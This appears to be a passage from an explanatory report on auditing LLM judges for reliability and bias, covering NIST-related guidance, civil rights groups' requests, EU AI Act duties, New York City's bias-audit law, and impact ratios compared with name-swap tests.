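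They also warned that wrong answer keys can distort measures of reliability. If an AI system is confident and right but the key marks it wrong, it looks overconfident. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every system scored better at predicting its own failures.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring. Its own advice on judges is quite specific. Evaluators should:

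- compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample
- consider using several judges or rubrics and measuring how often they agree
- keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model under test
- record the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and settings
- change prompts and settings only on separate data, and never on the items behind the final results

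If evaluators adjust the rubric until the gap between native and non-native speakers disappears on the 1,000 answers, they can no longer use those answers to test whether the gap would appear with new ones.

The Network's advice matches NIST's in many places, but this isn't independent confirmation, because NIST helped shape that advice and notes that the early consensus reflected its own work. The Network's guide tells evaluators in one sentence to check the grader for bias, but gives no method. The guide covers tests of AI models, so it doesn't discuss how to protect people whose work a judge grades.

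Some benchmarks set stricter rules for judges. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's records are enough to answer questions about its conduct. Anyone who adds an LLM judge to the benchmark must report how much repeated verdicts vary and how many outputs are malformed. For the 1,000 answers, reporting the number of malformed outputs would have revealed the 30 unreadable ones.

### What civil rights groups asked for

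Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, told NIST that its draft gives too little guidance on discrimination. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks for tests of disparate treatment and disparate impact in AI systems that affect areas such as housing, jobs, healthcare and education. *Disparate treatment* means that people from different groups get different outputs for identical inputs. *Disparate impact* means that outcomes differ between groups, even if the system treats identical inputs alike. The organisations also want results broken down by protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

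These requests come partly from NFHA's experience testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas based on their race. Automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. NFHA also worried that the provider might retire the judge and break the evaluation, so the organizations want evaluators to plan for replacing it. A plan should include a period in which the old and new judges grade the same answers. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether a change in the gap between demographic groups comes from the system or from the new judge.

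NIST may find it hard to agree to all these additions. In its AI Action Plan, the US government told the agency to remove references to diversity and equity from its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST slides, 2026). That instruction concerns a different document and doesn't forbid tests for discrimination, but it makes the additions less likely.

### Judges that grade people in the European Union

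The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes many LLM judges that evaluate people's work as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, assess job candidates, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A judge that grades students' exams or scores contact-centre employees would normally be covered, but one that only ranks chatbots would not.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that develop the system) and deployers (the organisations that use it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for certain biometric systems, so a school's log might satisfy Article 12 without containing the full prompt or the judge's raw output. Six months may also be too short for a student who appeals after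 a year.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Sending the student the judge's comments might not be enough, because they don't describe the system's role and may not give the real reason for the verdict.

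Article 10 of the Act also addresses the conflict between privacy and bias testing. It lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only under strict safeguards and when other data would not be enough.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement may not cover it. Schools and employers should check the consolidated text of the regulation before relying on the later date.

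### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The city's rules require the auditor to calculate an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law doesn't cover students' exams, but if the 1,000 answers came from job applicants, the ratio for non-native speakers would be 56/62, or 0.90. Even then, the auditor wouldn't have to calculate it, because the rules cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations.

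When a tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias against the best candidates. If the median is 6 and a judge gives one group's best candidates a 7 instead of a 9, the share of that group above the median stays the same, but an employer who interviews only the top few scorers will now overlook those candidates.

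The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer with a ratio of 0.5 could still meet the city's audit requirement by publishing that ratio.

### A selection ratio is not a name swap

The impact ratio compares different people's results, while a counterfactual test compares results for the same answer under different names. They can lead to opposite conclusions, as with these two invented judges:

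| | Group A's pass rate | Group B's pass rate | Impact ratio | Group B's pass rate under group A's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 36% | 0.60 | 36% |

Judge 1 has a perfect ratio, but group B wrote better answers and lost 10 points because of its names. Only the name swap detects this. Names don't affect judge 2, so the swap detects nothing, but group B passes much less often.

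Judge 2's ratio doesn't show whether group B's answers were worse or whether the rubric penalised an irrelevant feature common in that group, such as a dialect. Under US employment law, an employer whose selection method has a disparate impact may have to show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the rubric rewards standard English, the employer would need evidence that people who write standard English do the job better.
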